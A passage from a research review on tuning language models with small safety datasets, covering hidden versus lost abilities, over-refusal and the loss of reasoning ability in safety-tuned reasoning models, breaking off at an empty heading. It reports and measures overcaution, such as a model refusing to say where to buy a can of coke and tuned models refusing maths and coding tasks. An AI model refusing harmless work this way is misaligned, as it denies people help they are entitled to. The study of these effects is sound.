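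In-context learning declined most. After training on a series of classification tasks, Llama 2 7B chat's HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples, but from 59.0 to 24.2 with five examples in the prompt. Adding worked examples to a request is therefore not a dependable way for users to recover an ability, and it did not stop mT5 from answering "True" either. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) analysed a simplified form of attention and showed that tuning all the attention weights can damage in-context learning, whereas tuning only the value matrix preserves it.

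### Where recovery fails

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, looked for the point at which an ability goes from hidden to lost. They tuned Llama 2 base models on the Alpaca instruction data for ten epochs (complete passes through the data). After each stage, they tried to restore the original text pattern by training the model for one more epoch on ordinary web text. They chose passages that the base model already predicted well, so that this step would teach it as little as possible.

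The step restored the models' ability to predict web text. Early in tuning, it also brought scores on MMLU and the ARC science questions back to the base model's level or slightly above. The researchers call the earlier drop pseudo forgetting. But after about four epochs of tuning for the model with 7 billion weights, and two for the one with 13 billion, the restored models no longer reached their original scores, so some knowledge had apparently been lost.

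The study has two weaknesses. The base model in the comparison hadn't seen the extra web text, so some of the early recovery could simply come from more training. The losses are also small, with the 7-billion-weight model's MMLU scores all within about 6 points of each other. Memorised training answers and overconfidence both increased as training went on, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that they cause the later loss.

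Palit and colleagues offer a more exact account of the two kinds of forgetting, at least for facts. In their simplified model, each fact has a key, a vector that represents the question:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

All facts share the unit vector μ, while eᵢ belongs to one fact alone. The individual parts are nearly at right angles to one another, so the overlap between any two keys is about α. A training step on new facts therefore also moves the hidden state hₐ of an old fact:

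change in hₐ ≈ −η α d

η is the step size and d is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all shift together. If the new answers all come from one group of cities, the shift raises the scores of those cities for every fact, and old facts with other answers seem to disappear. But the differences between the old facts survive, so subtracting the shared shift recovers the old facts. A second, slower change erodes each fact separately, and this damage lasts.

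The researchers then tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion weights, on new facts and tracked its recall of old ones. When the new facts were about invented people with random employers and home towns, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, recall of the old facts never recovered on its own. Removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, though it also lowered recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. These results cover only factual recall in one small pretrained model, and nobody has shown that writing or reasoning behaves the same way.

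Tuning on a small safety set takes far fewer steps than the training after which Zhang and colleagues saw lasting loss. Four epochs on Alpaca's 52,000 examples in batches of 256 take about 800 steps, whereas ten epochs on 200 examples in batches of 50 take 40. If lasting loss depends on the number of steps, weight tuning on such a small set will mostly hide abilities. But if it depends on repetition, ten passes over the same answers could do lasting harm. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the size of the dataset, so we can't tell from their experiments which of the two matters.

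### What this means for a prompt that stays attached

Because a trained safety prompt can only hide abilities, something could in principle restore them while the prompt is still in place. No one appears to have tried this, so what follows is inference from work on weight tuning.

Function vectors would be a natural first test. A researcher could run the model without the safety prompt, record the vector for a task such as summarising, then attach the prompt and add the vector back. If the summaries improved, the prompt had probably been steering the model away from the task. If they didn't, the prompt might be interfering with the writing itself, for example by taking attention away from the request. The task account doesn't cover this kind of damage.

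Subtracting a shared shift would be riskier. A trained prompt adds nearly the same vectors to every request, much as weight tuning on new facts moves all the old facts together. But in the DRO study, the written safety prompts worked at least partly by moving harmful and harmless requests in the same direction, towards refusal. If a trained prompt also relies on that shift, subtracting it from every request would restore the ordinary answers but remove much of the safety, just as the edit to OLMo removed some of the new facts. The operator would have to subtract it only from harmless requests, which would require a reliable way to identify them.

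## When a few refusals teach a model to refuse harmless requests

A model that refuses a harmless request usually still has the ability to answer it. Over-refusal is therefore another way tuning can hide an ability. A small safety dataset can cause it without changing scores on general benchmarks. Most of the evidence comes from weight tuning.

### A few hundred safety examples among 20,000

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) studied how much safety data a developer has to add to ordinary instruction data. They started with 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn these into instructions and write safe responses, most of them refusals. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca and tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on the mixtures with LoRA for four epochs.

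Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on general tests, in per cent, barely moved:

| Safety examples added | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 34.8 | 79.7 | 30.2 |
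| 500 | 77.1 | 34.8 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
| 1,000 | 77.2 | 35.2 | 79.3 | 30.8 |
| 2,000 | 77.1 | 34.6 | 79.3 | 33.0 |

The win rates come from 300 instructions, so each has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and the differences between them are probably noise.

But these tests were unlikely to reveal over-refusal. The first three are multiple-choice and do not allow a refusal, and few ordinary instructions resemble harmful ones. When Bianchi and colleagues tried 50 harmless requests that sounded dangerous, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave over-cautious replies to more than half. The problem grew with the number of safety examples, without a clear threshold. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests of this kind.

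Newer models behave similarly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method, with 1,000 safety examples, to two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3 8B. The tuned models refused 21 to 34 per cent of 250 harmless requests of the same type.

### A can of coke

Both studies took their harmless requests from XSTest, for which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions that share words or topics with harmful ones. When given one of these questions, "Where can I buy a can of coke?", the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chat, running with Meta's safety prompt, replied that it could not explain how to obtain illegal drugs. Other questions are about killing time at an airport or building a weapon in Minecraft. The test also includes 200 harmful counterparts with minimal changes, such as killing a person instead of a Python process, to detect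 models that avoid over-refusal simply by answering everything.

The researchers sorted the responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, in which a model declines but also answers. Without a safety prompt, Llama 2 chat fully refused 14 per cent of the harmless questions and partially refused another 15.6 per cent. Mistral Instruct fully refused only 0.8 per cent of the harmless questions, but it also fully refused only 23.5 per cent of the harmful ones.

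Röttger and colleagues attribute refusals of harmless requests to lexical overfitting, meaning that a model reacts to a word such as "kill" instead of the meaning of the sentence. This explanation fits the pattern of failures, but they couldn't check it against Llama 2's training data because Meta has not published it.

Later studies mostly replace the manual sorting with a search for stock refusal phrases, which can overcount or undercount refusals. The search counted one helpful GPT-4 answer as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". On the harmless questions, the search put GPT-4's refusal rate at 13.2 per cent, while the manual count, including partial refusals, was 8.4 per cent. For Llama 2 chat without a safety prompt, the search found 26.8 per cent and the manual count 29.6 per cent.

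### Refusal triggers

Models may learn to treat harmless phrases, as well as dangerous-sounding words, as cues for refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that training ties refusal to everything in a harmful request, including its harmless parts. They call these harmless cues refusal triggers. One of their examples asks for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but "Can you help me" and "create a video" also come before the refusal, and the training loss doesn't distinguish them from the deception.

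GPT-4o extracts the triggers by listing the harmless events in a harmful request, then rewriting the request to keep these events but remove the harm. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents becomes one for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". If GPT-4o won't answer the new version, the researchers repeat the extraction. In practice, a trigger is a whole harmless request that closely resembles a harmful one.

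GPT-4o also rewrote each trigger at three distances from the original. Level 1 changes only the wording, level 2 may drop one detail and level 3 may drop any number. The researchers then tuned a version of Llama 3 8B from which others had removed the safeguards, using the loss

L = α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless requests)

With α = 1, the model trains only on refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests it refused:

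| Request | Before tuning | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The column for α = 1 is weak evidence for the trigger account, because a model that refused everything would produce nearly the same figures. The decline from 71 to 45 per cent in the last column is better evidence. In a tuned Llama 2 model, the everyday instructions that the model refused also had hidden states closer to those of the triggers than the instructions it answered did.

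The remedy is to use the triggers, with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the training data. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of them with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. The refusals came from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), an earlier study that had built a set of 256 safety examples. Results for the Llama 3 model, in per cent, were:

| Test | Before tuning | Alpaca data | Trigger data |
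|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions refused (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| School mathematics refused (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Hard harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The trigger data prevented many false refusals and reduced safety only slightly, but the model still refused most of the hard harmless requests. According to the paper's text, refusals fell below their level before tuning, but this did not happen in any of the ten comparisons for the two models tuned this way. Safety fell more when training used reinforcement learning instead of target answers. The model then answered 25.3 per cent of the harmful requests in SorryBench with trigger data, compared with 8.2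 per cent with Alpaca data.

A further comparison shows that similarity matters more than the amount of data. When the researchers built the harmless data from level 2 rewrites instead, the model refused 54.6 per cent of the Koala instructions, and with level 3 rewrites it refused 60.3 per cent. Both rates were close to the rate with Alpaca. This fits the DRO study of eight chat models, where even ordinary prompt tuning on closely matched questions reduced false refusals.

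Triggers don't explain all the refusals in the table. After tuning with Alpaca data, the model refused a larger share of school mathematics problems than of the triggers themselves, although such problems have little in common with requests for help with crime. Xue and colleagues attribute the refusals to ambiguous technical words such as "inject" and "execute", which is a plausible explanation for their database tasks but not for school mathematics. The model may have started to refuse by default.

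Bianchi and colleagues also used Alpaca data, yet their models kept answering ordinary instructions. Safety examples made up at most 9 per cent of their data, whereas α = 0.2 gives refusals a fifth of the total weight if the software averages each part of the loss separately. The starting models also differed, so the weighting may not fully explain the difference in results.

Developers can also collect look-alike requests directly. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses harmless requests with the role play or hypothetical framing typical of jailbreaks. The model answers each request four times, and one answer that isn't a refusal becomes the training target. The method drops requests that the model refuses all four times, which made up 9 per cent of the total for a model with 8 billion weights. That model's average refusal rate was 17.5 per cent, so if every request were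 equally likely to be refused, only about one in a thousand would be refused all four times. Refusals therefore cluster on particular requests, and the filter removes the ones on which the model most needs correction.

### Which safety examples help most

If each added refusal can teach a model new triggers for refusing, developers have reason to add as few as possible. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of examples improve safety most per example. They sorted Bianchi and colleagues' safety data into four types, based on whether the instruction was harmful and whether the response refused it. For each type, they added 50 examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples and tuned Llama 2 7B on the mix. Refusals of harmful instructions reduced harmfulness most, and helpfulness stayed about the same for all four types.

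The best results generally came from choosing such refusals and spreading them over different kinds of harm. The next table shows the percentage of attacks from the safety test SALAD-Bench that succeeded. Without safety data, about 58% succeeded.

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals spread over kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
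| 500 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Careful selection made the most difference at 150 examples and very little at 1,000. Doubling the number of examples from 500 to 1,000 lowered the attack rate by less than 2 points with either method, while refusals of harmless XSTest questions kept rising. Pham and colleagues conclude that a small, well-chosen set is better than a large one. In their abstract, they report that 0.05 per cent more data reduced harmfulness by 41 per cent, but their tables show that reduction with 100 extra examples, which is 0.5 per cent more data.

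The examples that work best for safety are therefore the same kind that create triggers. Selecting examples keeps their number down, and adding matched harmless requests limits how far the refusals spread. The two methods should therefore complement each other, although neither study combined them.

The wording of the refusals may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits safe responses into a refusal statement, such as an apology, and the reason for refusing. It identifies the refusal statement as a significant cause of false refusals. Training on the reasons alone might therefore do less harm, because they are usually specific to the request, unlike an apology that would fit any request.

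### Separating look-alikes before safety training

Lu and colleagues offer a more mathematical account of how refusals spread. When a model trains on a refusal of request x, its tendency to refuse another request, x′, changes roughly in proportion to

K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) · ∇z(x)

Here z is the score the model gives to a refusal as its first token, and ∇z is the gradient of that score with respect to the weights. This simplifies the full version, which compares the scores of all possible tokens. If K is large, weight changes that raise the refusal score for x also raise it for x′.

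Suppose the log-odds of refusal start at −5 for both a harmful request and a harmless look-alike. Training raises the harmful request's log-odds by 8, to 3, so the model refuses it 95 per cent of the time. If K makes the change for the look-alike 0.8 times as large, its log-odds rise to 1.4 and the model refuses it 80 per cent of the time. With a factor of 0.3, its log-odds rise only to −2.6 and the model refuses it 7 per cent of the time.

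Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, and that ordinary safety tuning hardly changed it. Their method, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), adds a stage before safety tuning. This stage trains roughly the first half of the network on 500 harmful requests and the 250 harmless XSTest questions, without using any refusals. The loss pulls hidden states in the same group together and pushes the two groups apart, with the strongest push on the pairs that are hardest for the model to distinguish. Safety tuning then follows Bianchi and colleagues' recipe.

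OR-Bench is a fairer test of over-refusal than XSTest because the training data included XSTest's harmless questions. The win rate in the last column compares each model's everyday answers with those of the model that had only ordinary safety tuning, so that model scores 50 by definition. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | OR-Bench requests answered | Safe responses to harmful requests | MMLU | Win rate |
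|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety tuning | 34 | 95 | 71 | 50.0 |
| with look-alikes in the tuning data | 53 | 95 | 72 | 49.9 |
| with "Surgical" editing | 71 | 93 | 71 | 35.7 |
| with DCR | 71 | 94 | 70 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary safety tuning | 59 | 93 | 61 | 50.0 |
| with look-alikes in the tuning data | 59 | 91 | 60 | 49.7 |
| with "Surgical" editing | 53 | 91 | 60 | 46.2 |
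| with DCR | 85 | 91 | 59 | 46.0 |

DCR made both models much more willing to answer harmless requests and reduced their safety only slightly, but their win rates fell by about 4 points. Adding look-alikes to the tuning data helped Qwen but had no effect on Llama 3. This looks worse than Xue and colleagues' result with trigger data, but the conditions were different. The 250 look-alikes did not match the harmful training requests and were outnumbered by 20,000 Alpaca examples.

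This account doesn't explain why harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes have such similar gradients. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) argues more broadly that existing methods give little insight into why training with correct labels still produces false refusals.

The formula for K also applies to prompt tuning if it uses gradients with respect to the trained prompt instead of the weights. No one appears to have measured K for a safety prompt. K could well be high, since the same vectors precede every request.

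### Refusing and answering worse are different harms

"Surgical" editing, a method by other researchers that changes a model's internal activations, doubled the share of OR-Bench requests that Qwen answered. But Qwen's win rate fell to 35.7 per cent, probably because it wrote worse answers. By contrast, the model with 2,000 safety examples in Bianchi and colleagues' study refused many more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, but its everyday answers were not visibly worse.

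A win rate can merge these two harms. If a refusal always loses the comparison, then

win rate = (1 − r) × q

where r is the share of requests refused and q is the win rate on the requests answered. Suppose that a model answers 100 instructions before tuning and wins 60 comparisons. Two kinds of tuning could then lead to the same result:

| | Refused | Answered | Wins | Win rate (%) | Win rate on answered requests (%) |
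|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Tuning A | 10 | 90 | 54 | 54 | 60 |
| Tuning B | 0 | 100 | 54 | 54 | 54 |

Tuning A made the model refuse more, and tuning B made its answers worse. The overall win rate is 54 per cent after either tuning, but counting refusals distinguishes the two problems. The distinction matters because adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data might fix A but would not help with B.

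The last column can mislead if the refused requests were unusually easy or hard. Suppose the model would have won 8 of the 10 comparisons in which tuning A made it refuse. It then wins 52 of the other 90, or 58 per cent, which looks like a drop in quality even though none of those 90 answers changed. To avoid this, researchers should compare answers from before and after tuning only on requests that the model answered both times. Partial refusals need their own category because they are part refusal and part poor answer.

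*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a model could satisfy all of the paper's safety measures by refusing every request. Even a score that counts false refusals can mislead. Xue and colleagues' summary score for the Llama 3 model adds the average refusal rate to the average rate of successful attacks. The untuned model, which answered most harmful requests, scored 89.95, about the same as the version tuned with Alpaca data, which refused nearly everything and scored 90.04.

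The win-rate formula implies that refusals alone could explain the six-point drop under ordinary prompt tuning in the DRO study only if the models had started refusing about 10 per cent of the AlpacaEval instructions. They refused 2 per cent of the harmless "How to" questions. Llama 2 chat with the short starting prompt would have had to start refusing about two-thirds of the instructions. If Zheng and colleagues kept the models' responses, they could count the refusals to check whether these explain the drops, without any new training.

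## Reasoning models tuned on small safety sets

Small safety sets can severely damage reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Tuning one such model on 1,000 safety examples cut its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems from 91.6 to 48.8 per cent. The studies that measured these losses all tuned model weights, and their explanations for the losses differ.

A reasoning model's output has two parts, a thought and a final answer. In the thought, which can run to thousands of words, the model may try an approach, check it and start again. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, note that reasoning models usually start out as ordinary chat models and keep much the same structure. Developers teach them to reason by training them on long worked solutions, often from a stronger model,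 or by using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

Tuning on a safety set normally teaches a reasoning model both how to think about a request and how to answer it.

### What 1,000 examples cost

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified, two-stage version of the process behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. The first stage teaches a chat model to reason, and the second trains the resulting model on safety data. They skipped the first stage by downloading three existing reasoning models with 32 billion weights each: s1.1, LIMO and a DeepSeek model. Their baseline was Qwen-32B-Instruct, the chat model from which they say all three derive.

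For the second stage, Huang and colleagues used two safety sets, each with 1,000 harmful requests and no harmless ones. They built the first, DirectRefusal, in which every thought is the sentence "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal follows. The second is a sample from SafeChain, an existing collection in which the thoughts are long and vary by request. The team tuned all the weights for five epochs, which took ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain on eight GPUs.

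They then counted harmful answers to 1,000 new questions and tested reasoning on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). The results for s1.1, in per cent, were:

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
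| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training had made the model much more harmful, and tuning on DirectRefusal almost eliminated the problem. But it also erased the gains from reasoning training and left the model scoring below the original chat model on these tests. Tuning on SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still gave nearly twice as many harmful answers as the chat model. Huang and colleagues call the loss of reasoning ability the "safety tax".

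They tested the other two models only on GPQA and harmfulness:

| Model | GPQA before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO 32B | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

DirectRefusal again made the models much safer and much worse at science questions. SafeChain fits the idea of a trade-off less neatly, because LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA after training on it and became no safer.

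### Why the safer set costs more

The fixed thought probably explains both effects of DirectRefusal. A long thought about a harmful request lets the model reason its way to a harmful answer, while a single sentence followed by a refusal doesn't. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a request for "the f word" in Spanish. The original s1.1 model reasoned for more than 700 words and then gave the word. After training on SafeChain, it still reasoned at length and listed other Spanish swear words. After training on DirectRefusal, it wrote the fixed sentence and refused.

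A reasoning model does better than a chat model on mathematics problems because of its long thought. All 1,000 examples in DirectRefusal share the same short thought, so tuning probably teaches the model this format first, just as mT5 learned to answer "True" or "False" to everything. The GPQA scores fit this explanation well. After DirectRefusal, the three models scored between 34.8 and 40.4 per cent, close to the chat model's 40.4, as expected if they still had the chat model's knowledge but had stopped working through the questions.

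Refusals might explain why s1.1 fell well below the chat model on MATH500, which skipped working can't easily explain. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) report that models fully fine-tuned on DirectRefusal often refused programming tasks. Common test software hides these refusals by starting each answer with a phrase such as "Below is a Python script", which forces the model to write code. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the phrase, and they suspect its use explains why SafeChain reported no such loss in programming.

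Part of the safety tax may therefore be over-refusal. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the models refused questions on the reasoning tests or how long their thoughts were, so we can't tell how large that part is.

### Rewriting the answers in the model's own words

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. However, they tested only training on target answers, and one of their results suggests that the trade-off might be avoidable. Training on SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1 point, or two questions out of 198. They suggested that the drop was small because a larger DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's answers, which would therefore resemble what the smaller model already writes.

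Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, turned this idea into a method. Before tuning, they ask the model to rewrite each thought from the safety set in its own words, then do the same with each answer. They leave the harmful request out of the instructions, so the model has nothing to comply with. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or contains phrases such as "here's a rewrite", they keep the original. They then tune the model as usual.

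They tested the method on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, with three safety sets of about 1,000 examples each. Besides DirectRefusal, they used STAR-1, whose long thoughts from DeepSeek-R1 refer to written safety policies, and R1-ACT. In R1-ACT, each thought judges whether the request is harmful and, if it is, stops with a stock phrase. Before tuning, the model averaged 57.8 per cent on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3 per cent of harmful requests. Afterwards, the averages in per cent were:

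| Safety set | Reasoning, original answers | Reasoning, rewritten answers | Safe responses, original answers | Safe responses, rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the answers prevented about three-quarters of the loss with DirectRefusal, more than half with R1-ACT and only a fifth with STAR-1. The average score of s1.1-32B was 68.4 before tuning, 47.0 after tuning on the original DirectRefusal data and 60.1 after tuning on the rewritten version. The safety tax therefore depends heavily on the wording of the answers, even when the requests and the decision to refuse stay the same.

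In a further test using the original DirectRefusal answers, accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 per cent as the set grew from 100 to 600 examples. In another, which held the size at 600, accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent as the share of rewritten examples went from none to all. Both tests apparently include a run with 600 original examples, which scored 16.4 per cent in the first and 29.0 per cent in the second. Repeated runs may therefore differ by a dozen points, which is still far less than the effect of rewriting.

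Xie and colleagues attribute the loss of reasoning ability to safety answers that differ from what the model would normally write. They compare each model's MATH500 solutions before and after tuning and find that accuracy falls as the solutions become less similar. This is weak evidence, because a model that starts getting problems wrong will write different solutions whatever the cause. The probability that the untuned model assigns to each original and rewritten safety answer would be a better measure, but they don't report it.

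Besides bringing the thoughts closer to the model's style, the rewriting made them more varied. DirectRefusal repeats one thought 1,000 times. Xie and colleagues give an example of a rewritten refusal with the thought "For safety, I must not answer this question", which is just as short but no longer identical to the rest. Some of the benefit may come from this variety. Having a different model paraphrase the thoughts would separate the two explanations, since the wording would vary without moving towards the tuned model's own style.

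The size of the safety tax is uncertain. Both groups tuned s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal for five epochs at the same learning rate, but Huang and colleagues then measured 48.8 per cent on MATH500, while Xie and colleagues measured 74.4 per cent. Differences in scoring may have contributed. Xie and colleagues allowed at most 5,000 tokens for the thought and answer combined, which probably cut off some long solutions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 per cent before any safety tuning, while an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size scored 57.4 per cent.

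### Changing fewer directions

Xue and Mirzasoleiman left the answers in DirectRefusal alone and changed how the model learned them. They started by measuring what full tuning does to the weights of a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model. For each weight matrix, they calculated the stable rank of the change:

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …) / s₁²

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, which give the strength of the change in each direction. Ten equally strong directions have a stable rank of 10, while one direction of strength 10 and another of strength 1 have a stable rank of 1.01. The stable rank was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. Earlier research had suggested that a model's refusals depend on only one or a few directions, so most of this change looked unnecessary and could be interfering with reasoning.

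LoRA limits the number of directions through the inner width, or rank, of its two matrices. At rank 1, the matrices shrink to two vectors, b and a, and with the study's scaling factor of 16 a layer computes

W′x = Wx + 16 b (a·x)

The update can only change the layer's output along b, by an amount that depends on how well the input x matches the vector a. If a matches the inputs from harmful requests but is nearly at right angles to those from algebra problems, the update hardly changes how the model does algebra.

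The experiments evaluated DeepSeek models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on four reasoning benchmarks and two safety tests. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The results, presented mainly as charts, show slight losses for the 14-billion-parameter model in programming and for the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME, and some gains for the 7-billion-parameter model.

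Even less tuning was often enough. In the largest model, rank 1 gave the best balance between safety and reasoning on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. Tuning one matrix per layer, the up-projection at the start of the feed-forward block, worked about as well as tuning the whole block. Tuning only layers 17 to 32 of 48 matched tuning all layers on AIME and GPQA and was slightly worse in programming. Tuning only the early layers or only the late layers did noticeably worse.

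To explain the results, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a simple linear model that learns a second task after a first. If the second task needs rank k and LoRA has a higher rank r, the error on the first task is at most about

C × (r − k) / D

C is the error of a model that always predicts zero, and D is the stable rank of the weights that solve the first task. With k = 1 and r = 4, the limit is 0.19 C for D = 15.5 but only 0.03 C for D = 118.5, so a first task that uses many directions can lose a few with little harm. Full tuning in this model forgets the first task entirely, but only because the analysis assumes training to convergence, where weights that the second task doesn't need shrink to zero. Training for five epochs on 1,000 examples stops far short of convergence.

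The theory suggests that LoRA should help less when the ability to be preserved is simpler than reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested LoRA on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and found no good balance between safety and performance on language-understanding tasks. They infer that instruction following uses fewer directions, but they didn't measure this, and the model was also much smaller than the others. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* found that LoRA on safety data had little effect on general performance, so the failure may be specific to this model or its training settings.

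Xie and colleagues also tried LoRA, at rank 16 and with the model stored at reduced precision. Together with their main results for DirectRefusal on s1.1-7B, this allows a comparison of both remedies. Each cell gives the average reasoning score, then the share of safe responses, in per cent:

| | All weights tuned | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 18.5, 99.5 | 58.0, 38.3 |
| Rewritten answers | 48.7, 96.3 | 59.2, 98.7 |

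LoRA with rewritten answers made the model safe without measurably lowering its scores on these tests. With the original answers, LoRA seems to have taught the model almost nothing, since five of the scores are identical to those of the untuned model. The training settings were probably the reason, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman used LoRA to teach refusals from the same safety set with a learning rate five times as high. The table therefore can't show how much LoRA would help without rewriting, because a model that learned almost nothing from the safety set would have kept its general ability anyway.

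### Learning from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning trains the model on responses it has just written instead of answers from another source. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *SAVeR²* after a short warm-up on 100 safety examples with target answers. For each harmful request, the model writes four responses, and GPT-4o scores them on whether the thought assesses the request's safety, whether the thought and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers safe, useful advice.

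The rewards that Sun and colleagues call verifiable don't meet the definition in the survey by Wang and colleagues. Under that definition, a verifiable reward comes from a simple fixed rule, such as a check that a sum is right, not from another large model. When human raters checked GPT-4o's scoring, they agreed with it 90 to 94 per cent of the time.

Training then makes responses more or less likely according to their advantage:

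advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Requests that are too easy or too hard are therefore of little use. Sun and colleagues estimated each request's difficulty from the rewards of several trial responses, dropped the easiest tenth, and favoured requests close to the average difficulty of the rest. When they chose requests at random instead, training failed to converge.

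They also mixed in mathematics, programming and general questions, and used gradient projection to remove the part of each safety update that would worsen reasoning. The table shows average scores for three DeepSeek models on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. "Single reward" is reinforcement learning that scores only whether a response is safe.

| Model | Before tuning | STAR-1 | Single reward | SAVeR² |
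|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 65.5 | 61.5 | 61.7 | 64.8 |
| 14B | 73.3 | 68.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

After training on 2,000 prompts, the 7-billion-weight model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. Its general average fell by less than a point, but it solved ten fewer of the 166 programming problems in LiveCodeBench, a 6-point loss partly offset in the average by gains on other tests. The version with these scores also seems to be the one that refused 48 per cent of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 5 per cent before tuning. Adding harmless examples lowered this to 22 per cent, but the paper's main comparison gives no general scores for that version. The claim that SAVeR² eliminates the safety tax is therefore too strong.

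Removing parts of the method shows that the reward design and the projection explain only some of the protection. When tuned without any general questions, the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 90.6 per cent on MATH500, down from 92.8 before tuning, though its LiveCodeBench score fell by almost 10 points. It also scored 90.6 per cent on MATH500 without the projection. None of these changes reduced performance nearly as much as DirectRefusal did in s1.1.

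Training on STAR-1 lowered the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score by only 4 points, whereas Xie and colleagues found that it lowered s1.1-7B's by 17. DeepSeek-R1 wrote STAR-1's answers, so they may have been more similar to the DeepSeek model's own output. But the two studies used different tests, and the models had learned to reason in different ways, so the comparison is at most weak evidence for this explanation.

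### Three explanations compared

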